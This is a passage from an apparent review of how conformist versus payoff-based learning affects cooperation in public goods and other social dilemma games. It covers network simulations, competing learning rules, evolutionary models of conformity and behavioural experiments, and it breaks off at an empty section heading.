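Manfredi and colleagues let every player use both rules. They placed 1,000 players with an average of four neighbours on three networks. The ring links each player to the nearest two on either side. The small-world network starts as the same ring, but each link has a 5 per cent chance of moving to a random player, which creates shortcuts. The scale-free network grows by adding players who each form two links. Half the players cooperated at the start, and everyone updated at the same time. For each whole value of r from 1 to 5, they ran every setting 300 times, for up to ten million rounds.

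Each player's weight on payoff, α, was drawn from a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. The weight on conformity, 1 − α, averaged 9 per cent under Beta(10,1) (weak in the table), 50 per cent under Beta(1,1) (moderate) and 91 per cent under Beta(1,10) (strong). The table entries are average final shares of cooperators.

| Network | r | No conformity | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
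|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ring | 3 | 70% | 81% | 87% | 100% |
| Ring | 4 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ring | 5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small-world | 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small-world | 3 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Small-world | 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Small-world | 5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scale-free | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Scale-free | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
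| Scale-free | 3 | 70% | 68% | 33% | 43% |
| Scale-free | 4 | 100% | 100% | 71% | 49% |
| Scale-free | 5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 54% |

Without conformity, a few defectors always survived on the ring, even at r = 5. Manfredi and colleagues explain this by calculating what small blocks of defectors earn when everyone else cooperates. Under their payoff-based rule, a player copies only neighbours who earn more, so a defector stays a defector as long as no cooperator it could copy earns more than it does. The last row extends their calculation to longer blocks.

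| Defectors side by side | Payoff of a defector at the end | Highest payoff of a cooperating neighbour | The end defector is safe up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4r | 4.4r − 5 | r = 12.5 |
| 2 | 3.2r | 4r − 5 | r = 6.25 |
| 3 | 2.6r | 3.8r − 5 | r = 4.17 |
| 4 | 2.2r | 3.8r − 5 | r = 3.13 |
| 5 or more | 2r | 3.8r − 5 | r = 2.78 |

At r = 5, lone defectors and pairs of defectors survive. They lead nearby cooperators to defect, but a larger block of defectors earns less per member and shrinks again. At r = 2, payoffs don't favor shrinking for a block of any length, which fits the complete collapse of cooperation at that value.

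Conformity removes this protection because a conformist update ignores the defector's high payoff. A lone defector has four cooperating neighbours, so cooperators make up 80 per cent of its neighbourhood, counting itself. In each round it therefore switches to cooperation with a probability of 0.8 times its conformity weight, or about once in 14 rounds for a player with the average weight under weak conformity. This was enough to produce full cooperation at r = 4 and r = 5.

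Without conformity, the game on the ring at r = 3 ended either in full defection or in a high level of cooperation. More conformity made cooperation win more often, and under strong conformity it always won. On Javarone's square lattice, however, the winner under very strong conformity depended on chance. One difference is that a cluster on a ring has two ends whatever its length, so it has no corners for conformity to wear away. Another is that every player on the ring sometimes responds to payoffs, whereas the fixed conformists on the lattice never do.

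Without conformity, turning the ring into a small world by moving about 100 of its 2,000 links cut average cooperation at r = 3 from 70 per cent to 1 per cent. The moved links act as shortcuts that let defectors into clusters of cooperators that would be compact on a ring. Conformity barely changed the averages, because it mostly eliminated the strategy that payoffs had already made rare, which was cooperation at r = 3 and defection at r = 4. Strong conformity occasionally reversed the result, with cooperators taking over in about 3 per cent of runs at r = 3 and defectors in about 1 per cent at r = 4.

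**The scale-free network.** Every run with conformity on this network ended in full cooperation or full defection, so the average level of cooperation estimates the chance that cooperation wins. Weak conformity made no clear difference. The fall from 70 to 68 per cent at r = 3 is smaller than the sampling error for 300 runs, which is 2 to 3 percentage points. Moderate conformity halved the chance of cooperation at r = 3. At r = 4, where cooperators otherwise always won, they lost more than a quarter of the runs. Manfredi and colleagues attribute the harm to hubs copying their poorly connected neighbours, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

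Under strong conformity, cooperation won about half the time at r = 3, 4 and 5, so payoffs had little influence there on which strategy took over. Payoffs mattered more at lower r, where cooperation won 20 per cent of runs at r = 2 and only 2 per cent at r = 1. Without conformity, cooperation always lost at r = 2. Strong conformity therefore raised cooperation where payoffs were against it and lowered it where they were favourable.

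About half the players on this network have only two neighbours, so about half the groups have three members. At a multiplier of r = 4, a contributor to one of those groups gets back 4/3 of the contribution. Some of the games at r = 4 and r = 5 are therefore not social dilemmas, but moderate or strong conformity still stopped cooperation from winning every time.

### Who pays what, and who belongs to which group

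In this model a cooperator contributes the full amount to every game, so a cooperating hub with 200 neighbours contributes 201 times. A hub might instead divide a fixed budget among its groups. Perc and colleagues report that networks with hubs promote cooperation much more under a fixed budget. Without conformity, cooperation became viable at an r of about 0.3 times the average group size, less than half the value required on lattices. A fixed budget gives hubs more influence, which conformity could take away. A conformist hub would still copy its neighbours, because conformist updates ignore costs. Manfredi and colleagues simulated only the version with the full cost per game.

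Letting every player host a group of all its contacts is a stronger assumption, because a person with 200 contacts must then belong to a group of 201. Perc and colleagues point out that people who collaborate with many others tend to do so in many groups of similar size. In their example, six people work in four groups. If a modeller records only who has worked with whom and lets everyone host a group, the model has six groups of two to six members.

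Some modellers keep the real groups by using a bipartite graph, with one kind of node for people and another for groups. In simulations based on data on scientists and their joint papers, cooperation did better with the real groups than with groups rebuilt from co-authorship links. When modellers gave two populations the same groups but different numbers of contacts per person, the groups mattered more for cooperation than the hubs. The overlap between groups seems to be an important reason.

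Those simulations used payoff-based imitation, so they leave open what conformists would do when the people they work with are not the people they watch. Conformists might follow the majority in each group separately or the majority of all their contacts, and the two can disagree. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) cautions that whether a group structure promotes cooperation may depend on the modeller's update rule. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (2025) found that overlapping groups can promote cooperation, and that on most such networks cooperation did better with group-based updates than with pair-based ones.

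### Conforming only in some situations

Under the learning-activity rule of Szolnoki and colleagues, players imitate less readily when they agree with their neighbours, and a higher q strengthens this effect. On the square lattice at q = 0, cooperators survived above r = 3.74 and took over at r = 5.5. As q rose, both thresholds fell and the range of r in which the strategies coexisted shrank.

The learning-activity rule has an advantage over adding fixed conformists because it reduces the lower threshold, which fixed conformists did not change until they were the great majority. Under this rule, a cooperator never defects merely because defectors surround it.

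Slowing everyone's learning helps cooperators because it affects the two sides unequally at a step in the border. Szolnoki and colleagues analysed this for the prisoner's dilemma, and the same reasoning applies to public goods payoffs. The defector at the step has two cooperating neighbours, and it can copy either of them or be copied by either. The cooperator beside the defector has two defecting neighbours, but the other has only one, so at q = 4 their learning activities are 0.06 and 0.004. The second cooperator therefore rarely copies the defector, and defectors lose most of one of their two ways to advance, while cooperators keep both of theirs. With β = 2, the value of r at which the border stands still falls from 3.33 at q = 0 to about 3.22 at q = 4.

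The process is slow. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.08 and q = 4 on an 80 by 80 lattice, cooperators were close to extinction after 10,000 rounds and became dominant only after about 41,000, so a short simulation would have missed their recovery. Most small, round clusters vanished, and the recovery started from sufficiently large clusters with straight borders.

In other models, whether a player conforms depends on its own payoff. Manfredi and colleagues discuss a public goods model on a lattice in which "rational" conformists follow the majority only when they earn more than their neighbours, and "irrational" conformists do so only when they earn less. Both kinds raised cooperation, but the irrational ones raised it far more. Quan, Dong and Wang (2022), in *Rational conformity behavior in social learning promotes cooperation*, call a player rational if it conforms only when dissatisfied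 with its payoff, which is close to the lattice model's definition of irrational.

A rule that makes players copy the majority when they earn less than their neighbours may support cooperation by protecting cooperators. Under payoff-based imitation, a cooperator who earns less than a defecting neighbour is the player most likely to defect. If most of its neighbours cooperate, copying the majority keeps it cooperating. The rule would not change the strategy of a lone defector in a cooperative cluster, because that defector earns more than anyone around it.

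The evidence from Quan and colleagues is harder to interpret because their players differ in two respects. Those who use the rational conformity rule can also choose a separate strategy for each group, while those who use the Fermi rule must play the same strategy in every group. Cooperation emerged reliably when players using the conformity rule were common. Some of this effect comes from their freedom to cooperate in good groups and defect in bad ones, which Quan and colleagues say strengthens reciprocity among cooperative groups. They also found that a suitable payoff threshold for dissatisfaction limits how far defection spreads from defectors with very high payoffs.

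Fang, Benko and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissimilarity-driven behavior and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* that when players who copy the minority ignore payoffs, the population typically moves towards equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. This increases cooperation when r is low and defectors would otherwise win. If these players copy the minority only when they earn less than their neighbours, cooperation does no better than without them. Copying the majority was most useful under that same condition.

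### Cooperation that spreads like an infection

All the models so far in this section rely on simulation for their main results. Aurachman and Punzo instead write an equation for each player on any connected network. They adapt the susceptible–infected model of epidemics, in which healthy people catch a disease from infected neighbours and never recover. In their version, cooperation spreads in place of the disease, and its rate of spread depends on the payoffs, so it can be negative.

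Let x_i be the degree to which player i cooperates, from 0 to 1, and let m_i be the average degree of cooperation among the player and its neighbours. The equation is

dx_i/dt = (m_i − x_i) + g_i (1 − x_i) m_i,

where g_i is the payoff advantage of cooperating:

g_i = (R − T) m_i + (S − P)(1 − m_i).

The term m_i − x_i represents conformity, which pulls each player towards the local average. The other term makes cooperation spread when it is advantageous (g_i > 0) and decline when it isn't. Aurachman and Punzo call this a public goods game, but the payoffs come from a two-player game averaged over the neighbourhood. The outcomes depend on the signs of R − T and S − P.

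| Payoffs | Outcome |
|---|---|
| R < T and S < P (prisoner's dilemma) | Everyone defects |
| R > T and S > P (cooperating always pays) | Everyone cooperates |
| R < T and S > P (snowdrift) | Everyone cooperates to the degree (S − P)/(S − P + T − R) |
| R > T and S < P (stag hunt) | Everyone cooperates or everyone defects, depending on the start and the network |

The replicator equation gives the same outcomes without conformity. If all players have the same x, then m_i equals x_i, so the conformity term is zero and only the replicator equation remains. Averaging pulls players together but, much like copying a random person, doesn't favour the majority strategy, so it isn't conformity by the narrow definition. This is why the prisoner's dilemma has no tipping point here, although other models of conformity produce one.

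Conformity still affects how the network reaches its outcome. For a player who cooperates fully, 1 − x_i is zero, so only the pull of less cooperative neighbours, not payoffs alone, can reduce its cooperation. If the local average is 0.8, the player's cooperation falls at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time. Aurachman and Punzo therefore warn that conformity can break up cooperative clusters and make cooperation collapse throughout the network.

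The proof that the snowdrift mixture is stable uses an inequality that can fail when players have different numbers of partners, so on such networks the evidence for its stability comes from simulations. These included one on a network of 39 tailoring employees and one on a mobile phone network of 1,984 people, and both settled at the predicted mixture.

In a stag hunt simulated on a network of 475 nodes with S − P = −2, the population ended in defection when R − T was 1 and in cooperation when R − T was 2, from the same random start. In a well-mixed population, raising R − T from 1 to 2 would lower the tipping point from two thirds to one half. In the ten-player examples, cooperation needed a larger R − T to spread on densely connected networks.

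## Whether conformists persist when learning rules compete

The models so far fix in advance either the share of players who conform or the probability that each player conforms. But people can copy each other's learning rules, and they may drop a rule that serves them badly. If conformists earn less than their neighbours, they could disappear, along with any cooperation that depends on them.

### Letting the rules spread on a lattice

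*Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2018) lets the two rules compete on a square lattice. Half the players start as cooperators and, independently, half start as conformists. Both kinds update their strategies as in Szolnoki and Perc's model. Unlike in that model, each player also occasionally compares payoffs with a random neighbour and may copy that neighbour's learning rule, with the same Fermi probability that payoff-followers use for strategies. A conformist is therefore likely to give up conformity if a neighbouring payoff-follower earns enough more. Players copy strategies and rules separately, so a defector can adopt a cooperator's rule and keep defecting.

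With R = 1 and P = 0, the values of T and S determine the game. These are the outcomes from a random start:

| Game | What survives |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (T > 1, S < 0) | Only defectors |
| Snowdrift, high T and very low S | Only defectors |
| Snowdrift, moderate T and S | Mostly cooperators only, over a much larger area than under payoff-following alone |
| Snowdrift, a small region inside that area | Cooperators and defectors of both kinds |
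| Snowdrift, very high T or S | Payoff-following cooperators and defectors |
| Stag hunt (T < 1, S < 0) | Only cooperators or only defectors, with a larger cooperative area than under payoff-following alone |

In the snowdrift game, payoff-followers settle into a mixture of cooperators and defectors, while conformists form uniform blocks. Everyone inside a block of conformist cooperators earns 4. Conformist defectors earn 0 inside their blocks, so payoff-followers have no reason to copy their conformist learning rule. Conformity by itself favours neither strategy, but when learning rules compete, conformists can attract imitators to their rule only if they cooperate.

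At T = 1.4 and S = 0.4, a payoff-following defector on a straight border with conformist cooperators earns 1.4, and the cooperator facing it earns 3.4. If the defector compares its payoff with that neighbour's, it will almost certainly copy something from the neighbour. In Szolnoki and Chen's run with these payoffs, conformist cooperators eventually took over the whole lattice.

Conformists lose when a mixture of cooperators and defectors earns more on average than uniform cooperation. If the two alternated like the squares of a chessboard, cooperators would earn 4S and defectors 4T, an average of 2(T + S). This exceeds 4, the payoff from uniform cooperation, when T + S is above 2. Real mixtures are less orderly, which may be why conformist cooperators survived beyond this threshold. At T = 1.5, where the threshold is S = 0.5, they still occupied some of the lattice when S was 0.82.

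In a stag hunt with T = 0.89 and S = −0.3, Szolnoki and Chen put payoff-followers on the left half of a lattice and conformists on the right. Defectors soon dominated the left half, and the conformists nearest to them began to defect. Then a region containing both payoff-following and conformist cooperators formed and spread until it prevailed across the lattice.

Conformist and payoff-following cooperators made up for each other's weaknesses. At a step in the border, a defector earns 1.78 and the cooperator beside it earns 1.4, so a payoff-following cooperator there tends to defect. A conformist cooperator with mostly cooperating neighbours keeps cooperating. Conformist defectors can hold or advance only along a regular border, and payoff-following cooperators make the border irregular, which leaves some of those defectors outnumbered. The two kinds of defector can't help each other in a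 similar way, because defectors gain nothing from having other defectors nearby.

Competition between the learning rules did not noticeably help cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. Fixed conformists had done much better in the weak version of that game, where a large enough share of them sustained cooperation up to T = 1.5. The difference is probably because the flexible model starts with only half conformists and lets them switch rules. Early on, many conformist cooperators have a neighboring defector with a higher payoff, and they can copy its payoff-based rule and then its strategy.

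Once everyone on the lattice cooperates, or everyone defects, all players earn the same whichever learning rule they use. Which rule takes over then depends on chance, so conformists may disappear from a fully cooperative lattice or take over one where everyone defects.

Another competing rule is to copy from successful groups. In *When groups attract*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) let three success-based rules compete in public goods games on networks of overlapping groups. Under the first, players copy a successful individual from any of their groups. Under the second, they choose a successful group and copy a random member. Under the third, they consider both individual and group success. Players copy the chosen player's strategy and learning rule together, and occasionally try a random combination of the two.

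Cooperation did best under the rule based only on groups, and cooperators were the players most likely to use it. The five-player game shows why. With four cooperators and one defector, the defector earns 3 and the cooperators earn 2 each. A learner who looks for the most successful individual will tend to copy the defector, while one who copies a random member of this successful group will copy a cooperator 80 per cent of the time. In five networks of collaborating politicians, the multiplier needed for cooperators to outnumber defectors averaged 0.10 times the group size under the group rule and 1.21 times under the individual rule.

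A learner who chose the successful group and then followed its majority would copy a cooperator every time. None of the three rules does this, so whether conformists could persist against such learners is still an open question.

### The cost of finding out

In Szolnoki and Chen's model, neither learning rule takes time or effort. In practice, finding out the payoff of each choice takes both, and a conformist avoids much of that work by copying the most common choice. This saving is the main reason to expect conformity to survive, but it depends on other people having learned the payoffs. If everyone follows the majority, the majority's choice reflects only an accident or a fact that was true long ago. Information then becomes a public good too, with those who seek it as contributors and those who copy as free riders.

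Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used a thought experiment about copiers and individual learners in a changing environment. Copiers do well when they are rare, because most of the people they copy have learned about the environment for themselves. As copiers spread, they increasingly copy each other's outdated choices. The population settles into a mixture in which both types do equally well, and it is then no better off than a population without copiers.

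Conformity might improve on random copying by filtering out mistakes. Henrich and Boyd examined this in the 1998 paper that contains their bride price example. In their model, people live in separate regions, each with one better behaviour, which can change from one generation to the next. Genes determine how much a person relies on copying and how strongly that copying favours the majority. Almost everyone begins as a pure individual learner. The simulations varied how often the environment changed, how reliable people's own observations were, and how many people migrated.

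Strong conformity evolved in most of the 152 runs. In one series, people's own observations pointed to the better behaviour 84 per cent of the time and 2 per cent of people migrated:

| Chance that the environment changes in a generation | Share of learning that is copying | Strength of conformity, D |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | Close to 1 |
| 30% | 20% | Above 0.8 |
| 40% | Still lower | About 0.8 |

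Conformity did less harm than one might expect after a change, when the majority is wrong, because people copied less in unstable environments and there were plenty of individual learners to correct the majority. Conformity also helped migrants adopt the local behaviour quickly. Conformity became weaker when there was no migration, or when people's own observations were barely better than guesses.

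*The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* also reports that conformity usually evolves in competition with random copying. The exception is a minority group whose best behaviour differs from the majority's. Its members mostly observe people from the majority, so conformity gives them no advantage.

These results explain why people might have a general tendency to conform, but they are weak evidence about cooperation. In them, conformity competes only with random copying, not with copying successful people. They also concern behaviour that benefits the person who adopts it, and cooperating in a public goods game does not benefit the cooperator.

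### Conformists against best responders

Conformists' saving in cognitive effort matters more directly when they compete with players who work out their best move. *Conformism across games* (Rozzi, 2025) compares these two types in two-player games where the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player. Best responders need to know both the payoffs and what others are doing, which lowers their payoff by a cognitive cost κ. Conformists only need to know which strategy is more common. A type becomes more frequent if it earns more than the other once κ is subtracted.

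Rozzi's main result is that conformists are never a minority once the shares of the learning rules settle. In the snowdrift game with T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 0, for example, the mixed rest point is two thirds cooperators, where both strategies earn 2.67. While conformists are fewer than half the population, they all cooperate because that is the common choice, and best responders split between the two strategies so that exactly two thirds of the population cooperates. Conformists therefore earn the same game payoff as best responders and avoid κ, so they spread.

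Conformists' advantage shrinks once they make up more than two thirds of the population, because cooperation is then too common for the best responders to restore the balance, even if they all defect. At 70 per cent conformists, a cooperator earns 2.7 and a defector earns 2.8. If κ, the cost of best responding, is 0.1, conformists and best responders both end up with 2.7 and their shares stop changing. A population of best responders alone would earn 2.57 after costs, so copying raises the average here, unlike in Rogers's argument. His copiers rely on information that gets worse as they multiply, whereas here the best responders keep adjusting for the conformists until too few best responders are left.

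A conformist majority can also settle on defection, leaving the best responders to cooperate. If κ is small, the best responders then do better, and conformists decline until they are no longer a majority. A large κ can preserve the defecting majority. At κ = 1.4, it is stable at 80 per cent of the population, so only 20 per cent cooperate. With the same κ, conformists who had settled on cooperation would replace the best responders entirely, and everyone would cooperate. Rozzi notes that conformity can therefore raise or lower cooperation. The model doesn't determine which convention a population settles on.

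Rozzi's argument doesn't carry over to the five-player public goods game with r = 3.75, where defecting always earns 0.25 more than cooperating. Suppose that conformists see the whole population, make up a majority of it, and cooperate. Best responders defect and earn 0.25 − κ more than the conformists. If κ is above 0.25, conformists do better and cooperation lasts. If it is below 0.25, best responders spread until cooperators lose their majority. The conformists then defect too and earn κ more than the best responders, so conformity survives without cooperation.

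A κ above 0.25 also seems unlikely in this game. Defecting is the best choice whatever the others do, so a player has to work that out only once, whereas in a snowdrift game the best choice changes with what others do.

### Conformity that evolved for something else

If conformity is useful because it solves information problems, people may have carried it over into social dilemmas. Kido and Takezawa (2024) simulated this possibility in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*. ("Exapted" describes a trait that evolved for one use and later served another.) The simulated people live in groups of 16 and choose whether to cooperate and whether to punish defectors. Each person weighs material payoff against two social motives, a wish to do what the group considers right and a wish to do what most members do. Genes set the strength of both motives. More cooperative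 groups leave more descendants, as do individuals with higher material payoffs within each group.

In a social dilemma, conformity, or the wish to match others, stayed close to zero when it started there, even with competition between groups. When it started at an average of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, cooperation evolved under a much wider range of conditions. With no moral rule in favour of either cooperating or punishing, about 60 per cent of people cooperated and the average strength of conformity rose to 0.59.

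Conformity often turned out to be a temporary support, though. Two kinds of cooperative society emerged, and they differed sharply:

| | Conformity-based | Punishment-based |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength of conformity | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Share who punish | 10% | 48% |

Cooperation tended to be higher in the punishment-based societies. Many runs started out conformity-based and later became punishment-based. Conformity kept some groups cooperative and others uncooperative, which allowed genes for enforcing the group's moral rule to spread. Once enough people punished defectors, conformity faded. In the war simulation by Guzmán and colleagues, by contrast, punishers could not last without conformists.

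Kido and Takezawa's result depends on the behaviour each generation starts with. In the main model, young people start with random behaviour. When they inherit their parents' behaviour instead, conformity keeps defection in place wherever it has become established, and cooperation cannot emerge.

### When people compare satisfaction as well as money

Selection in Kido and Takezawa's model acts on material success, but a taste for conformity might fare better if people imitate those who seem contented. *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (Zimmaro, Grilli and colleagues, 2025) models a well-mixed population in which each player has one probability of cooperating and another of saying that cooperation is right. Players get utility from money, from acting on their own stated belief (coherence), and from stating a belief that fits other people (conformity). They copy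 players with higher total utility, and can also copy the weights those players put on coherence and conformity.

Conformity applies to what players say in this model, and this turns out to be decisive. It can follow an injunctive norm, by matching other people's stated beliefs, or a descriptive norm, by matching their actions. When the weight on conformity could evolve in the prisoner's dilemma, these were among the stable outcomes:

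- **Full cooperation.** Everyone believes in cooperation and practises it. Players care about coherence and hardly at all about conformity.
- **Shared belief without action.** Under injunctive norms, everyone can come to value conformity and profess a belief in cooperation while nobody cooperates.
- **A split population.** Under descriptive norms, a larger group can value coherence and cooperate while a smaller group values conformity and defects. Both groups say that cooperation is right.

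A taste for conformity can persist without helping cooperation. People lose nothing by saying what others say, and in the split population the conformists are the free riders. When Zimmaro and colleagues let all the weights evolve in a snowdrift game, about 65 per cent of players almost always cooperated and 34 per cent almost never did. The cooperators put nearly all their weight on norms, but almost none of that weight on conformity. The defectors cared only about money, so any weight they gave conformity had no effect.

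These outcomes depend heavily on how satisfaction compares with money. In the model, perfect agreement is worth 1 and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 0.125, so a player who weighs money and norms equally can gain eight times as much from agreement as from cooperation. When Zimmaro and colleagues raised the material stakes, players came to care less about norms. In simulations that started from full cooperation, larger benefits lowered the rate of cooperation. A taste for agreement would spread less easily if people mostly noticed one another's money.

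### Responding to others within a repeated game

In a long relationship, responding to others can itself benefit a player. Dong and colleagues studied this with conditional strategies that combine an opening move with a degree of response. In their public goods game, players move their contributions some fraction of the way toward the others' average each round, and tit-for-tat players move all the way.

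This response is part of a strategy, not an update rule, so it affects cooperation differently from conformist learning. In a large population, one person's defection barely affects the majority that conformist learners see. In a repeated game, a defector's partners respond directly to the defection, which can make it unprofitable.

Tit-for-tat resists invasion only if the game is long enough. Let E be the expected number of rounds in a prisoner's dilemma. Two tit-for-tat players each earn R per round, or RE in total. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns T in the first round and P in each later round, or T + P(E − 1) in total. This is less than RE when E > (T − P)/(R − P). Tit-for-tat must also resist a player who defects first and then copies the partner's last move. That player and a tit-for-tat player take turns exploiting each other, so each alternates between earning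 T and S. The invader earns less than RE when E > (R − S)/(2R − S − T). Dong and colleagues show that if E exceeds both values, no strategy that starts with less than full cooperation can invade. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the values are 2 and 3, so the game must last more than three rounds on average.

In a public goods game with n players, the condition is

E > (n² − 2n + r)/((r − 1)n).

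The five-player game needs 1.4 rounds with r = 3.75 and 3.4 rounds with r = 2. With r = 3.75 and 50 players, it needs 17.5 rounds, because each player in a larger group has less influence on the average that the others follow.

Responding to others doesn't raise contributions by itself. If all members of a group respond equally strongly, their total contribution stays the same from round to round. But responding does increase the reward for starting generously, because others then contribute more in later rounds. Selection therefore favours generous openings only if players respond strongly enough. With four players, r = 1.6 and ten expected rounds, they must close more than a third of the gap between their own contribution and the others' average each round. Below a third, selection favours contributing nothing.

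Cooperation remains vulnerable because selection doesn't maintain this responsiveness. In a group where everyone contributes fully, a responsive player and an unconditional cooperator behave identically and earn the same. Responsiveness can then drift below the threshold by chance, and cooperation collapses. Among defectors, players who contribute nothing at first but respond to others can likewise multiply by chance, and once there are enough of them, a generous first contribution becomes advantageous. In Dong and colleagues' simulations of the public goods game, the population swung between cooperation and defection.

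The prisoner's dilemma behaved the same way when R + P was no greater than S + T, as in the donation game, where the two sums are equal. When R + P was greater, as with R = 4, P = 2, S = 0 and T = 5, cooperation could last. In that case, when responsiveness fell slightly below the threshold, selection pushed it back up before cooperation declined very far.

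## Experiments with people

Modellers can set the strength of conformity to any value, but in real people it has to be measured. Experimenters have asked whether people are disproportionately likely to copy the majority, whether they still do so when cooperating lowers their own payoff, and how this affects contributions.

### Do people copy majorities more than proportionally?

The best-known conformity experiments don't show whether people copy the majority more than proportionally. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match a line to one of the same length, after several of his confederates had all picked the same wrong line. Some people went along with the confederates. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007), in *Conformists and Mavericks*, compared some of Asch's results with the narrow definition of conformity, which requires a more than proportional response.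 The share of people who gave the wrong answer was smaller than the confederates' share of the group, so the results don't meet that definition. They don't show anticonformity either, because Asch's subjects could see the right answer for themselves, which drew them away from the confederates' choice.

Efferson and colleagues designed an experiment without this conflict. Seventy students in Zürich chose repeatedly between a red and a blue technology. Payoffs varied at random, but one colour paid about 38 points on average and the other about 30. Thirty students, the individual learners, saw their own payoff after every choice. The other 40, the social learners, saw no payoffs, only how many of a group of five individual learners had picked each colour. Over each block of 25 rounds, the share of individual learners who chose the better colour rose by about 30 percentage points, so their majority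 was worth following.

Afterwards, 28 of the 40 social learners said they had tended to follow the majority. Their choices fitted Boyd and Richerson's rule well, with D = 0.38. At that value, a learner who sees three of five people choose red will choose red 75 per cent of the time, and one who sees four of five will do so 88 per cent of the time. A learner who copied one of the five at random would choose red 60 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively.

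The other 12, whom Efferson and colleagues call mavericks, barely reacted to the numbers. Their estimated D was −0.48, but the rule fitted them badly, so it's safer to say that they ignored the majority than that they opposed it. If they picked each colour half the time, the 40 learners together would choose red 68 per cent of the time after a three-to-two majority for red and 76 per cent after a four-to-one majority. A population with this mix would enlarge a small majority but shrink a large one, so it would never become uniform.

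Social learners who conformed more earned more. The experiment's main limitation for the study of cooperation is that following the majority was profitable or, at worst, harmless, so the results can't show whether the same people would follow a majority into a choice that cost them money.

### When cooperating is costly

The evidence for conformity gets much weaker in social dilemmas. Natsumeda and Yokota estimated D at zero when they asked people about everyday dilemmas. They used the formula

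D = (9/4)(r₀ − 3r₁ + 3r₂ − r₃),

where r₀ to r₃ are the rates of cooperation when none, a third, two thirds and all of the other group members cooperate. Any straight line gives zero, and the average rates lay almost exactly on one. A conformist response would rise faster in the middle than at the ends and give a positive number. The estimates for single dilemmas ran from −0.23 (paying for bicycle parking) to 0.34 (buying the dearer beef), and none was distinguishable from zero.

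The rate of cooperation is about 48 per cent plus 0.26 times the percentage of others who cooperate. A group that kept responding this way would settle at about 65 per cent cooperation wherever it started, so it would have no tipping point. Two stable outcomes would be possible only if, over some range, cooperation rose by more than one percentage point for each one-point rise in others' cooperation.

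Individuals may still have reacted sharply to the number of cooperators, because each answer was a yes or a no. If nobody became less willing to cooperate as that number rose, 48 per cent of answers were yes whatever others did, 26 per cent were no even when everyone else cooperated, and the remaining 26 per cent switched from no to yes somewhere in between. The average rises in a straight line because the switching points were spread evenly. The average is what matters for a group whose members all see the same numbers, but it shows little about how any one person decides. The dilemmas were imaginary, and people answered for the different numbers of cooperators in a fixed order, which may have prompted them to say yes more often as the numbers rose.

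In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior* (van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing, 2015), 200 people, mostly students, played several games for real money in groups of five. Before each decision, they could pay a small fee to look up information about their group-mates. Most requests were for either what all four group-mates had done in the last round or what two of them had done and earned. A month later, van den Berg and colleagues sorted 160 of the same people into 16 groups of frequency-watchers, who had favored the first kind of information, 8 groups of success-watchers, who had favored the second, and 8 mixed groups. All the groups then played a social dilemma for 20 rounds.

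Groups of frequency-watchers cooperated more than groups of success-watchers (p = 0.013) and earned more as a result. In the first round, before anyone could look anything up, the two types of people cooperated at almost the same rate, 36 and 35 per cent. The later gap therefore probably came from what people looked at, not from how generous they were to begin with.

But the frequency-watchers weren't conformists. Those who had cooperated in the last round were more likely to cooperate again if more of their group-mates had cooperated. Those who had defected switched to cooperation 35 per cent of the time however many group-mates had cooperated, whereas a conformist would have kept defecting if the rest of the group had defected.

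This asymmetry changes the dynamics. In a simulation based on the experiment, van den Berg and colleagues assumed that people looked up information 36 per cent of the time, and that defectors who looked up nothing cooperated in the next round 16 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, a defector in a group of frequency-watchers starts cooperating about 23 per cent of the time whatever the others are doing. Such a group can't get stuck in full defection, and the real groups did settle at intermediate levels of cooperation. According to Natsumeda and Yokota, a later study found the same pattern in the UK and China.

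It's also unclear how much of the gain came from watching the majority and how much from not watching payoffs. Molleman and colleagues separated the two effects in their models by replacing conformist updates with random ones. The experiment doesn't allow that comparison, because everyone who ignored payoffs also chose to look at frequencies.

Van den Berg and colleagues also discuss a study of cooperation in 14 Indian villages, which found neither conformity nor copying of successful people. They point out that its analysis assumed that everyone learned in the same way, which could have hidden both.

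### Players on lattices

*Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments on networks that show a similar asymmetry between cooperators and defectors. Cooperators become clearly more likely to cooperate again as more of their neighbours cooperate, while defectors respond only weakly. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation.

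Hou and colleagues offer an explanation without conformity. In their model, people sometimes imitate neighbours, with a slight preference for successful ones. At other times they try the opposite strategy for a while and go back if it earns less. Imitation alone makes people more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours do, because there are more cooperators to copy. Trial and error then strengthens this link for cooperators and weakens it for defectors, because a player surrounded by cooperators does well with either strategy and so has reason to keep it.

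The review also describes an experiment by Arne Traulsen and colleagues (2010) that measured how people update their strategies on a network. Players sometimes switched to a strategy that none of their neighbours was using, which no copying rule allows. They made such switches more often from cooperation to defection than the other way, and cooperation fell below 30 per cent. This is a problem for the lattice models in which conformists keep the borders of cooperative clusters smooth, because a player who tries defection in the middle of a cluster opens a new border there. In another experiment, by David Rand and colleagues, players made such switches more often towards cooperation, and fixed networks did help cooperation.

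Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, had 400 people play a prisoner's dilemma in groups. Fifteen groups played on a fixed lattice, and in the other 10, players' neighbours changed after every round. The researchers found that people updated their strategies consistently across the two treatments, and in a way that does not promote cooperation on networks.

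### Reciprocity against conformity

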